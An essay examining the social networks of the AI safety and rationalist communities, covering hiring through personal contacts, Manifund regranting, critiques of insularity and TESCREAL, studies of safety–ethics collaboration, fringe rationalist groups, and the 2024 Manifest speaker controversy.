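Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, describes a survey of people running leading organisations in the field. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) draws on that survey to advise job hunters to go to events, especially in Washington, and names EA Global as a good place to meet employers. It also advises them to do work in public so that employers can see their ability. This second recommendation is more useful to people who live far from Berkeley.

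Personal contacts matter at least as much for jobs outside research. *AI safety is maturing* (2026) draws on seven interviews with staff at AI safety organisations and one written reply, covering jobs in operations, management and running programmes. The interviewers were themselves trying to move into the field. Nearly all the participants said or implied that most hires came through someone they knew, for example through "a relationship built at a conference". Some had tried advertising openly and received few applications, or applications from people who knew too little about the field. Chatbots have made it harder for applicants without contacts to stand out, since a well-written application no longer shows that the applicant can write or think clearly.

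The practice also causes problems for employers. One organisation had people from research backgrounds running its operations, and needed to correct their work and train them. Hiring managers who have spent their whole careers in AI safety or effective altruism also find it hard to judge a CV from government or industry. Yet one organisation hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety, who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved its work. Several participants thought outsiders could do the same in most such jobs. But a commenter who had run a small AI safety group thought people would need much more time to understand the field's disagreements about strategy.

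The interviews are too few to settle the matter, and *AI safety is maturing* acknowledges that its authors' own job searches made them likely to see a problem. One participant didn't see one, because a small research organisation had just filled its vacancy through a recommendation. But hiring by recommendation saves the employer time, and the disadvantage falls mostly on people who weren't considered. An employer can be happy with a recommended candidate and never find out that a better one in Lagos or Manila had no one to recommend them.

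That person can do something about it, but usually at their own expense. Ali needed $500 and a night on a bus to meet 47 people, and someone further away would need far more, on top of the ticket. Travel grants help a few people. EA Global now seems to give them to those who need them, since attendees at London in 2025 used about 98% of the support it approved, compared with 70–75% in the past.

Employers could also rely less on who they know. Many already give candidates for operations jobs a sample of the work to do, although it isn't clear that these work tests measure the right skills. Some of the organisations MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship. They also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations that any employer could use. MATS itself takes open applications, so people without contacts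 can get in, but only about 120 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme received offers. Those who do get in leave with the references and contacts they lacked.

### Grants through acquaintances

Personal judgement also decides a good deal of funding. Manifund gives budgets to people who know the field, called regrantors, and lets them choose what to support. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that this is fast and simple, and that it can find projects that haven't applied for money. New groups with no record to show a large foundation benefit most.

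Manifund's best example is Timaeus, an AI safety research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. The four included Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. Timaeus has since merged with an organisation called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date. Manifund thinks public comments by Kidd and another regrantor, Evan Hubinger, probably also helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

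Manifund argues that a few successes like this can prove the programme's value, because a small number of grants produce most of the benefit in this kind of giving. One enormous success can outweigh many failures, but this example doesn't show that Timaeus would otherwise have gone unfunded, or that regrantors find such groups better than an open competition would.

Regrantors sometimes rely on their friends' judgement as well as their own. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, wrote that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", according to Manifund. Relying on colleagues can be reasonable, since they may know more than he does, and in this case the money went to a group far from Berkeley. But it also means that two endorsements of a project may rest on one person's opinion.

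Some grantees also become grantmakers. Several of Manifund's regrantors in 2025 had earlier received its grants, among them Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research after a MATS fellowship. Former grantees know what a small group needs, but they are also likely to know the same people as their funders. In a comment on Manifund, Kidd listed his posts at MATS and on the board of a London research centre, along with several projects he advises, and called the conflicts of interest obvious. To reduce them, he funded only part of the project he was commenting on and left the rest to other donors. The project aimed to measure the impact of AI safety organisations, which, as far as he knew, hardly anyone had done in public.

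## The charge that the community is closed to outsiders

AI safety can look like a private club when employers hire people they know and grantmakers trust their friends. Critics tend to treat three claims as one: that the same people keep meeting one another, that they come to believe the same things, and that their shared beliefs have too much influence on policy. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a group could meet constantly and still disagree, or agree and have no influence.

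Records of who works with, funds and lives with whom are enough to show that the same people keep meeting. It is harder to show that this makes them think alike, since shared evidence can also produce agreement. Researchers would have to record people's opinions before and after they joined, and compare them with those of equally well-informed outsiders. Anyone who says the group has too much influence on policy has to trace particular decisions to its advice and explain why that advice deserved less attention. Most existing measurements are of who works with whom.

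### A field with its own institutions

Belfield used the term "epistemic community" to explain why AI researchers and campaigners had so much early success. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) applies the term more critically to a narrower group. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously) have merged into a single AI safety community. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

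Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student realises that the community behind these choices is also shaping how companies, journalists and policymakers think about AI. The researchers conclude that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They expect the community's ideas to keep entering public debate because its members now work throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organisations.

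Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community sustains itself, but they don't measure how closed it is. Conferences are not among the four activities they study, though LessOnline grew out of a forum and Manifest is about forecasting. Economists also have their own career advice, prizes and forecasts. Because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, their work can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than other fields.

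Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces some of the personal ties. The testing organisation METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder. These ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, although Transformer's interviewees thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith.

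The field's publishing habits also keep outsiders away. Many safety researchers post their work online because even a fast conference takes about three months. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." That attitude would keep a group closed even if nobody meant to exclude anyone. It also leads to duplicated work, and language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, keep rediscovering known methods.

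Insiders still disagree about what to work on. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a few people have too much say over research priorities, but his dissent shows that not everyone follows them.

Some gatherings make a shared belief visible. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the rationalists, describes a winter solstice ceremony that drew nearly 500 people to a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. The ceremony's founder, Raymond Arnold, helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven and put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%. At the darkest point of the ceremony, he told the audience he didn't think they were going to make it. Doubts are probably harder to voice after an evening like that.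 But people chose to come, so the ceremony may attract believers more than it creates them.

### Who writes papers with whom

Much of the criticism comes from AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI ethics and AI safety work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers.

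The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If authors in two fields of similar size chose collaborators regardless of subject, the figure would be about 50%, so the separation is real. But the study also labels 51% of the authors "mixed", because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The 83.1% figure doesn't account for this group, since the separate results for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to exactly that number if the calculation uses only two categories. The "mixed" label is also loose, because a single keyword from the other list can be enough for it to apply.

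The other results are less dramatic. Five co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But with shuffled labels, the share was still 52.9%. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks. This dependence therefore comes mostly from a few authors having very many collaborators rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

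In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score papers from a set of 3,555 on AI safety and AI ethics. It scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and whether it combined the two fields' concerns. The model classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but did little with its ideas, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack and less likely to take the other two approaches.

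The 95.4% figure is less serious than it sounds because a paper can be labelled disengaged just for not mentioning the tensions, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss them. Someone measuring the error rate of a face recognition system has no particular reason to discuss human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accept that some separation is useful, because independent groups can pursue different ideas without having to compromise.

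*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that the technical ones collaborated across disciplines less often. It recruited mainly through a conference for both fields, whose attendees are probably more open to such work than most researchers.

None of these studies identifies rationalists or festival guests. An engineer who has never heard of LessWrong counts as a safety author after publishing a safety paper, and a well-known LessWrong writer who avoids academic conferences may be missing from the co-authorship data. The studies are good evidence that two research fields mix too little to learn much from each other, but weak evidence about the people who go to Lighthaven.

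### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object to where the community's ideas came from. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that that movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those pursuing AGI.

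In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, Jaiswal (2025) describes two waves of eugenics. The first, beginning with Francis Galton, aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to change people within one generation. Transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond human limits, links the two because twentieth-century eugenicists first developed it. Gebru and Torres see AGI as a continuation of the same project of creating a superior being.

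Transhumanists usually answer that they want individuals to choose for themselves, whereas the old eugenicists used state power. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres calls this "liberal eugenics" and doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. The talk on embryo selection at LessOnline in 2025 shows that the question is still relevant at the festivals.

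Even if this history is entirely correct, it doesn't show whether an advanced AI could escape human control. Galton also pioneered the statistical measure of correlation, and scientists don't reject a correlation because of his views on breeding. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by its origin. To argue from a belief's ancestry that people are wrong to hold it now, Gebru and Torres must also show that people hold it because they inherited it and have no good independent reason for it.

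Whether the origins of the community's beliefs undermine its fears about AI can be checked one belief at a time. Gebru and Torres argue that the community's preoccupation with IQ comes from the eugenicists. If a forecast of superhuman AI assumed that IQ captures everything important about intelligence, a flaw in that assumption would weaken the forecast. But someone can fear a machine that is better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion without having an opinion about IQ. Guests at The Curve, for example, were frightened because AI agents had broken into a real company.

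The history is more useful as a reason to look for prejudice today. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures and point to approving references to Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence they regard as racist. Manifest's choice of speakers in 2024 raised similar concerns. Such evidence would count against the community whatever the origins of its ideas, but it doesn't show how common the views are. Torres described an early article for the project as a catalogue of some of the more egregious examples, and examples selected that way are a poor basis for estimating what thousands of people think.

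In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, an animal welfare researcher and rationalist, objects to grouping the seven movements together. Brennan concedes that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions people in Silicon Valley share. For example, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will transform the future. Yet plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the main disagreement is factual, since whether people give AI priority over climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten humanity within 30 years. This is a good reply to the grouping, but it doesn't address the claim about eugenics.

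Another defender, in *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics but admits that the movement has too few women and people of colour.

Gebru and Torres also make a better argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. They say that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do any task, so companies should build AI for specific, well-defined tasks. Some safety researchers agree about testing but may draw a different conclusion.

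### When a small group cuts itself off

A few groups on the edges of the rationalist community have cut themselves off dangerously. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with such groups. The essay focuses on three groups: Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; Leverage Research, an independent research organisation; and the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths.

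Leverage began with an ambitious theory of psychology. Members practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation. Trainers also ran "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more and left some people with panic attacks. Researchers began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor, but many gradually came to believe the occult was real.

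Living together made it harder to notice that something was wrong. Leverage's researchers shared housing, which seemed a sensible way to save money, and the organisation provided meals, transport and help with mental health crises. Friends, partners and colleagues were often the same people. Research teams kept their work secret from one another, so the more sensible teams couldn't correct the others. The wider rationalist community added to the isolation, because members went to fewer parties when they had to defend Leverage at each one.

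But group houses don't always have this effect. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also recruited young people who thought the future of humanity depended on them. One resident arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program, and now works as a programmer and gives money to charity. Workshops don't always have this effect either. CFAR sometimes blurred the line between teaching, management and therapy, but it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

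Brennan thinks a group's health depends on how its members spend their days. Groups that wrote papers, learned to program or built something tended to stay healthy, because they could tell from results in the outside world when they were failing. Groups that spent up to ten hours at a time on tense discussions of one another's motives tended to go wrong. Even inside Leverage, the team that helped start a cryptocurrency was more functional than the teams devoted to debugging.

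Most interviewees insisted that the beliefs also did damage. For years the Zizians had defended an obscure decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. One man accused of murdering a witness against them seems to have had little contact with their leader apart from reading her blog, so neither a group house nor a workshop can explain that case.

Fear of AI makes some people easier to exploit. A person who believes that the world may end soon, but can't find a job preventing it, may join anyone who offers them a role. Brennan therefore wants the community to be honest about how few people get such jobs. The advice to newcomers is to keep work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to check surprising claims with someone they didn't meet through the group.

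Brennan's essay can't show that rationalists form such groups more often than other people. One interviewee suspected that they are merely "more interestingly dysfunctional", and many Bay Area groups outside the community have the same obsession with psychology. Brennan also knew many of the people personally, which encouraged them to speak openly but made the interviews less representative. The comparison between healthy and unhealthy groups is more convincing. It also suggests that a festival is fairly safe, since guests go home after a few days, although a vulnerable person could still meet a dangerous group there.

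### How much influence is too much

Duncan writes that people from the rationalist subculture now staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what AI safety means. His main example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Evan Hubinger, the Manifund regrantor who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right.

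This is clear evidence of influence, but it isn't obvious that the influence was undue. Coxon had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up shares that would have vested two months later. A legislator could reasonably take him seriously without caring who his friends were. Hubinger's agreement adds less than an independent expert's would, since the two men worked at the same company.

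The companies' own rules are better evidence that the community's priorities have become policy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined the frameworks in which AI companies explain when they will restrict a dangerous model. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. The frameworks alone don't show whether the companies chose these dangers because a single failure could kill a great many people or because discrimination would be more awkward for them to measure and fix.

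Silva and Oduro also classified 69,290 conference papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from their definitions, because a paper mainly about discrimination counted as ethics. But only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Even researchers who mainly study loss of control could be expected to ask more often who would be hurt first.

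Outside the companies, the safety community's influence is more uneven. Roytburg and Miller point out that UNESCO's recommendations on AI focus on fairness and don't address long-term catastrophe. The US government also opposes the kind of limits Newton heard speakers discuss at The Curve.

Defenders also reply that AI safety now extends well beyond its founders. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and found work on a wide range of practical problems, most often noisy or unusual data. But its search terms included words such as "robust", which engineers used long before rationalists took an interest in AI. The review therefore shows that many outsiders work on safety in a broad sense, but it provides much less evidence about who works on loss of control.

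Silva and Oduro's figures support the reply better, because their definition of safety is close to the rationalists' own. By that definition, safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4%). Using a somewhat broader definition, Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors who had published only on safety. If all 600 guests at LessOnline in 2025 had been among them, they would have made up about 6%. Most people who write about AI safety have therefore probably never been to LessOnline. A few funders and companies can still decide what many of those authors work on, as Hendrycks complained.

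The Curve does invite opponents, including the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a firm with little sympathy for people who want to slow AI down. But its guests share the premise that AI will be transformative, which leaves little room for people who think this is hype, a view much closer to the objection many ethics researchers make.

The tight network also has an innocent explanation. Few people worked on AI safety in its first decade or so, and they got to know one another, shared houses and sometimes married, much as academics do. This explains the early years well, but applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so employers and funders have less excuse for relying on people they already know.

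### Written standards for research

Personal connections would matter less if strangers could check research more easily. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a written code of eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Reviewers, funders and laboratories would use the code to score studies on a three-level scale. A study would need more evidence if the consequences of being wrong were more serious.

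The code is meant to make claims easier to audit and wouldn't certify any AI system as safe. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might do, which is the premise of Gebru and Torres's argument against building one. He compares the code to clinical trial rules, which can't rule out every side effect but make a claim about a drug easier to challenge.

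In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers himself. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but only one met his standard for openness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, but even that would be low for a field concerned with irreversible disasters. A larger study is under way, with a second person also scoring the papers.

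Some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the code includes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for disputes about hazardous information. This could help in cases such as METR's report on Anthropic. But companies have little reason to go first, because a laboratory that adopts the code alone takes on extra work and exposes its weaknesses. Navaie therefore looks to institutions that could get many laboratories to adopt it together.

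The code would also need checkers who are independent in practice. A reviewer who used to work with the authors and depends on the same funder may be reluctant to embarrass them. Roytburg and Miller suggest that conferences appoint review panels with members from both AI safety and AI ethics, which would give some of AI safety's harshest critics a regular part in checking its work.

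## The dispute over speakers at Manifest 2024

The Manifest festival ran from 7 to 9 June 2024. A week later, the Guardian linked several of the festival's advertised guests to racism and eugenics. An attendee then made a similar complaint on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Austin Chen, who had sent most of the invitations, replied there within days.

### The guest list

Some of the contested guests had also attended the first Manifest, in 2023. Manifest's *Special Guests* list for that year includes the political writer Richard Hanania, the academic Jonathan Anomaly, and Simone and Malcolm Collins, who campaign for people to have more children. In August 2023, a month before the festival, HuffPost revealed that Hanania had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s.

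Readers objected to the 2024 speaker list well before the event. In the comments on Manifold's *Come to Manifest 2024* (2024), one asked what made the Collinses good speakers. Chen answered that they had written a book about forms of governance, and that he believed their education charity used prediction markets to forecast how students would do. Another reader worried about giving a platform to people known for supporting eugenics.

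The first reader then listed some of the couple's recent video titles, including "Starship troopers prove leftist ideology is evil". This reader argued that organisers who invite a speaker endorse the way that person thinks, even if they don't agree with the person's conclusions. Saul Munn, Chen's co-organiser, replied that the couple's panel in 2023 had been among the festival's best rated. He also admitted that he had spent "a minute or two" on their work and was relying on his colleagues' opinion of it. He hadn't seen the videos and said the titles didn't encourage him.

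The website eventually advertised 57 people. Chen first called them all speakers, then conceded that "special guests" was more accurate, because about nine of them, including Hanania, gave no talk. Being listed was an honour even for those nine or so, since special guests wore a different-coloured badge and could go to a private dinner on the Saturday. Most had free tickets, and 10 to 15 got help with travel or lodging.

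The contested guests who did speak mostly kept to other subjects. Anomaly talked about screening embryos, and Razib Khan, who writes about genetics, speculated about the future of biology. Brian Chau, whose organisation wants AI developed as fast as possible, debated the campaigner Holly Elmore on whether to pause development, and also gave a talk on the economics of envy. An organiser told the Guardian that they had not invited anyone to talk about race and IQ.

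### What the Guardian reported

The article, by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, covered both the FTX estate's lawsuit against Lightcone and the histories of Manifest's guests. Its headline began "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), written by an attendee, defended most of the people it named.

| Guest | What the Guardian reported | What defenders answered |
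|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Anomaly | His 2018 paper "Defending Eugenics" called for a "non-coercive" or "liberal" eugenics, and academics protested | He means voluntary choices, such as picking a spouse or screening embryos |
| Razib Khan | The New York Times dropped him a day after hiring him, when Gawker publicised his contributions to a far-right magazine and the anti-immigrant site VDare | The complaint is about where he published, and he wrote to VDare only once |
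| Steve Hsu | He resigned as a vice-president of Michigan State University in 2020 after a union and a student body accused him of promoting scientific racism | He is a curious academic whose interests were bound to cause trouble |
| Brian Chau | He had a history of racist and sexist posts, including false claims about George Floyd and a claim that the US is "Black supremacist" | His false claim that Floyd was a domestic abuser is no proof of racism |
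| Richard Hanania | He had written white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym | He has apologised, and now spends much of his time mocking the populist right |
| Robin Hanson | He is "misogynistic" | The word ignores a long and varied research career |

The reply about Hsu came from a member of Lightcone's staff. The others are Quillette's.

Critics found several factual errors in the article. Wilson and Winston called Manifund a prediction market run by Manifold, but it is a separate programme that gives grants. Oliver Habryka said they were also wrong that FTX money had bought the campus, and that they had misidentified the owner and registered agent of the company that holds the property. They reported that he hadn't answered a request for comment, but he said he never received one. The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections.

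A more serious problem was that the "group" in the headline was Lightcone, which was only Manifest's landlord. Quillette also objects that the article treated effective altruists, rationalists and AI executives as one movement. The distinction matters for AI safety because many of the rationalists at Manifest wanted to slow AI down, and Chau had come to argue against them. Someone who read only the article could easily have thought they were on the same side.

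None of these errors concerns what the guests had written or done. Nobody disputed that Anomaly wrote the paper, that Hsu resigned after protests, or that Hanania had been a white nationalist. Hanania has said that his early posts encouraged racism and misogyny. The argument was about what follows from such facts, and Quillette is less convincing on that. It accuses the Guardian of relying on the word "eugenicist" to suggest Nazism, but Anomaly put "eugenics" in his own title, and the Guardian quoted his qualification that it should be non-coercive. Quillette also calls accusations of racism slurs rather than arguments, but an accusation can be insulting and still be true, as part of the one against Hanania was.

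His more recent views were harder to establish. In 2023, after police arrested a man over the death of a Black passenger on the New York subway, Hanania tweeted that "these people are animals", whether they harassed people on the subway or wore suits. Many readers thought he meant Black people. When a forum commenter asked him about it, he said he had meant criminals and those who make excuses for them, that he had been emotional, and that he knew how it looked. His defenders thought people should accept this explanation, but his critics thought that, given his history, he no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt, and asked why he hadn't deleted the tweet.

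### What guests heard

A pseudonymous guest who had stayed for LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest wrote the EA Forum review. The reviewer had a very good time, found people "extremely friendly" and would probably go again, but wrote that the invitations had also attracted people who came mainly to discuss "human biodiversity", a label for the belief that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. These people would mention an interest in "demographics" or use a slur, then watch how the other person reacted. The reviewer counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest who fit this label, as well as several prominent ticket holders.

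The reviewer gave few examples of what people said, fearing that details would reveal who had written the post. Some of the post's claims also needed correcting. The reviewer named one notorious figure who, according to an organiser, did not attend, and later regretted a passage that seemed to associate one speaker with antisemitism. However, the main complaint has some support from a critic of the festival, who reported that a friend had also heard slurs there.

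A Black guest who nearly stayed away because of Hanania walked past a conversation in which someone asked Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains", which the guest said "did not feel great". The guest also enjoyed talking with several of the "edgy" people, raised objections with one of them, who listened, and left feeling fine. But the guest thought many other people wouldn't have, and asked the community not to mistake those people's reaction for a lack of curiosity.

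Chen looked for complaints in the feedback forms. Of the 234 people who returned one, 15 (about 6%) said the worst thing about Manifest involved the other people there, including edginess and the shortage of women. Two of the answers made Chen feel that the organisers had got something wrong. The share of guests who heard something offensive could be much higher than 6%, because the form didn't ask about it. The reviewer had also filled in a form, and didn't recall mentioning the racism.

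Nobody knows how many guests shared these interests. One commenter guessed that more than a tenth were curious about human biodiversity or would join a discussion of it, which would be over 60 people. Another replied that they would happily join such a discussion, although they thought many of the claims were bunk. The guess therefore includes both believers and skeptics who are willing to discuss the topic.

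### Why Chen invited them

Chen put "racists" in quotation marks in the title of his reply. He wrote that he found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful and wouldn't have invited him based on those alone, but that Hanania's longer essays and their professional dealings had suggested there was more to him. Hanania had used prediction markets heavily and promoted them to conservatives.

He also thought a forecasting festival would naturally attract disagreeable people, since a bet needs somebody on each side. Some large prediction markets have more right-wing than left-wing users, and he preferred this to an echo chamber. He hoped opponents who met in person would find it harder to forget that the other side was human. A little evidence suggests this can happen. One critic of Hanania recalled Chen saying that Hanania had softened slightly on transgender people after meeting some at the first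 Manifest.

The organisers had worried that they were inviting too many controversial people. Chen described the danger as evaporative cooling, in which moderate people leave a group, making it more extreme and driving out more moderates. For example, if 60 of 600 guests come for the provocation, they make up 10% of the crowd. If 100 of the others stay home the next year, the 60 make up 12%, and a few more people may decide that the event isn't for them. To counter this, Chen invited people who were "warm, kind and gracious", among them the AI researcher Katja Grace and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He later thought he could have gone further.

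Critics doubted that this could work. Inviting a few more kind philosophers wouldn't reduce the number of former white nationalists, and that number is what matters to someone who doesn't want to spend a weekend with one. The kind guests also weren't political opponents of the provocative ones, and a left-wing polemicist would have balanced Hanania better than a gentle researcher whose views on race nobody had heard. Chen wrote that he cared much less about how Manifest looked than about how it felt to be there, and that the guest's review had troubled him more than the Guardian's coverage.

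### What an invitation costs other people

Much of the objection concerned people who stayed away. The professional forecaster who avoids Manifest because of its "edgy" guests didn't want to help balance them out and only wanted to talk about forecasting. Another person who works on prediction said they would hesitate to attend a festival with a similar guest list. Hanania's supporters could also threaten to stay away. One guest, who had appeared on Hanania's podcast and valued arguing with him, told the forecaster that if only one of them could attend, it should be Hanania. A right-wing reader who liked many of effective altruism's ideals said that banning such speakers would make conservatives feel unwelcome.

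Any guest list puts somebody off, but the two sides don't lose the same thing. A conservative who finds Hanania missing loses an interesting conversation, while a Black guest who finds him honoured may spend the weekend wondering which of the strangers at dinner think Black people are less intelligent. Some people can shrug this off, as the guest who wrote about it mostly did, but the organisers were asking only some guests to do so.

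An invitation also raises a guest's standing. Manifest advertised its special guests to sell tickets, which works only if readers believe the people listed are worth meeting. Hanania gained some of the respectability of Nate Silver and Scott Alexander by appearing beside them. His defenders answered that the community also gained influence through him, since he had used his standing with conservatives to argue for prediction markets and against factory farming.

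The remaining harm falls on organisations that had no say in the matter. People who work on AI safety use these festivals, and Guardian readers read about them in an article about racism. Several effective altruists argued that they had to criticise Manifest publicly because outsiders would take silence for consent. One person thought the criticism did more harm than the festival, and guessed that without the forum posts fewer than a tenth as many effective altruists would have heard that Hanania attended. No one has measured whether the dispute led any AI safety group to lose a recruit, a grant or a politician's attention. Such losses are possible if Habryka is right that Open Philanthropy avoided grants that might embarrass Dustin Moskovitz.

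One LessOnline guest argued for the opposite policy by pointing to AI. The guest wrote that the struggle for power over AI will get rougher as it becomes more important, and that effective altruists are unlikely to win because others are better at such struggles. In the guest's view, effective altruists can offer good ideas, but a community that punishes people for breaking taboos will have fewer of them. The guest added that taboos tend to multiply, since calling something taboo is an easy way to win an argument.

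A critic compared this to a country that loses a war and moves its defence budget to the universities because it has better scholars than soldiers. Good ideas about AI are useful only if somebody with power listens, and people may stop listening to a movement they find repellent. The LessOnline guest replied that good ideas needn't be shocking, but that people who are free to discuss anything are more likely to think of them. That may be true of a research group. It is harder to see what AI safety would have lost in 2024 if people had heard about embryo screening or prediction markets from somebody else. But a stricter policy could have prevented events like the debate between Chau and Elmore, which put two real opponents on one stage.

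### Judging arguments and choosing guests

Some of Manifest's defenders relied on decoupling, the habit of judging a claim apart from the person who makes it. On this view, it would be a mistake to reject someone's views on prediction markets because they have written hateful things about race. Chen also cited an essay in which Scott Alexander argues that one brilliant idea is worth many bad ones, so people should judge thinkers by their best work.

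This is good advice for a reader, who can take the brilliant idea and ignore the rest without harming anyone, but it doesn't help an organiser decide whom to honour with a place on a list of 57. People at a festival can discuss Hanania's case for prediction markets without inviting him, and if it didn't matter who made an argument, there would be little reason to put names on the website. Chen didn't separate the ideas from the person either. He wanted notable guests, and he judged Hanania by his essays, his tweets and his manner in person. If an organiser weighs all that, a guest's contempt for other guests is relevant too.

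Forecasters have another reason to look at a speaker's whole record, because they trust people who have been right before. Bad reasoning about race should therefore lower their confidence in the speaker's reasoning on other subjects, at least a little. How much depends on the subject, since many people who are careful in their own field are careless about politics.

A willingness to say forbidden things is also not a reliable sign of an independent mind. It would be evidence of one only if independent thinkers were more likely than others to hold racist beliefs, and ordinary prejudice is a much more common source of those beliefs. The economist Bryan Caplan, who accepts the research on IQ, wrote in 2017 that others who publicly defend it are "a scary bunch". He found that when a stranger brought up low IQ in Africa, there was about an even chance that forced sterilisation or mass murder would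 come up next. He thought this was partly because the stigma around the subject keeps sensible people quiet. If so, an organiser who invites people known for discussing it will tend to get the less sensible ones.

Decoupling does protect the other guests from unfair judgement. Going to hear Nate Silver does not mean that someone shares Hanania's opinions, and the forecaster who refused to attend apologised for any suggestion that it did.

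### Where to draw the line

Chen's defenders also doubted that anyone could draw up a list of banned speakers fairly. The critics' own lists differed, which supports this doubt. The Guardian's article covered Hsu and Hanson, but the reviewer left Hsu out of the eight and thought the article's description of Hanson was unfair. One critic wanted to exclude only Hanania, Chau and the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin hadn't attended Manifest, but he had held a party at his house for people who had.

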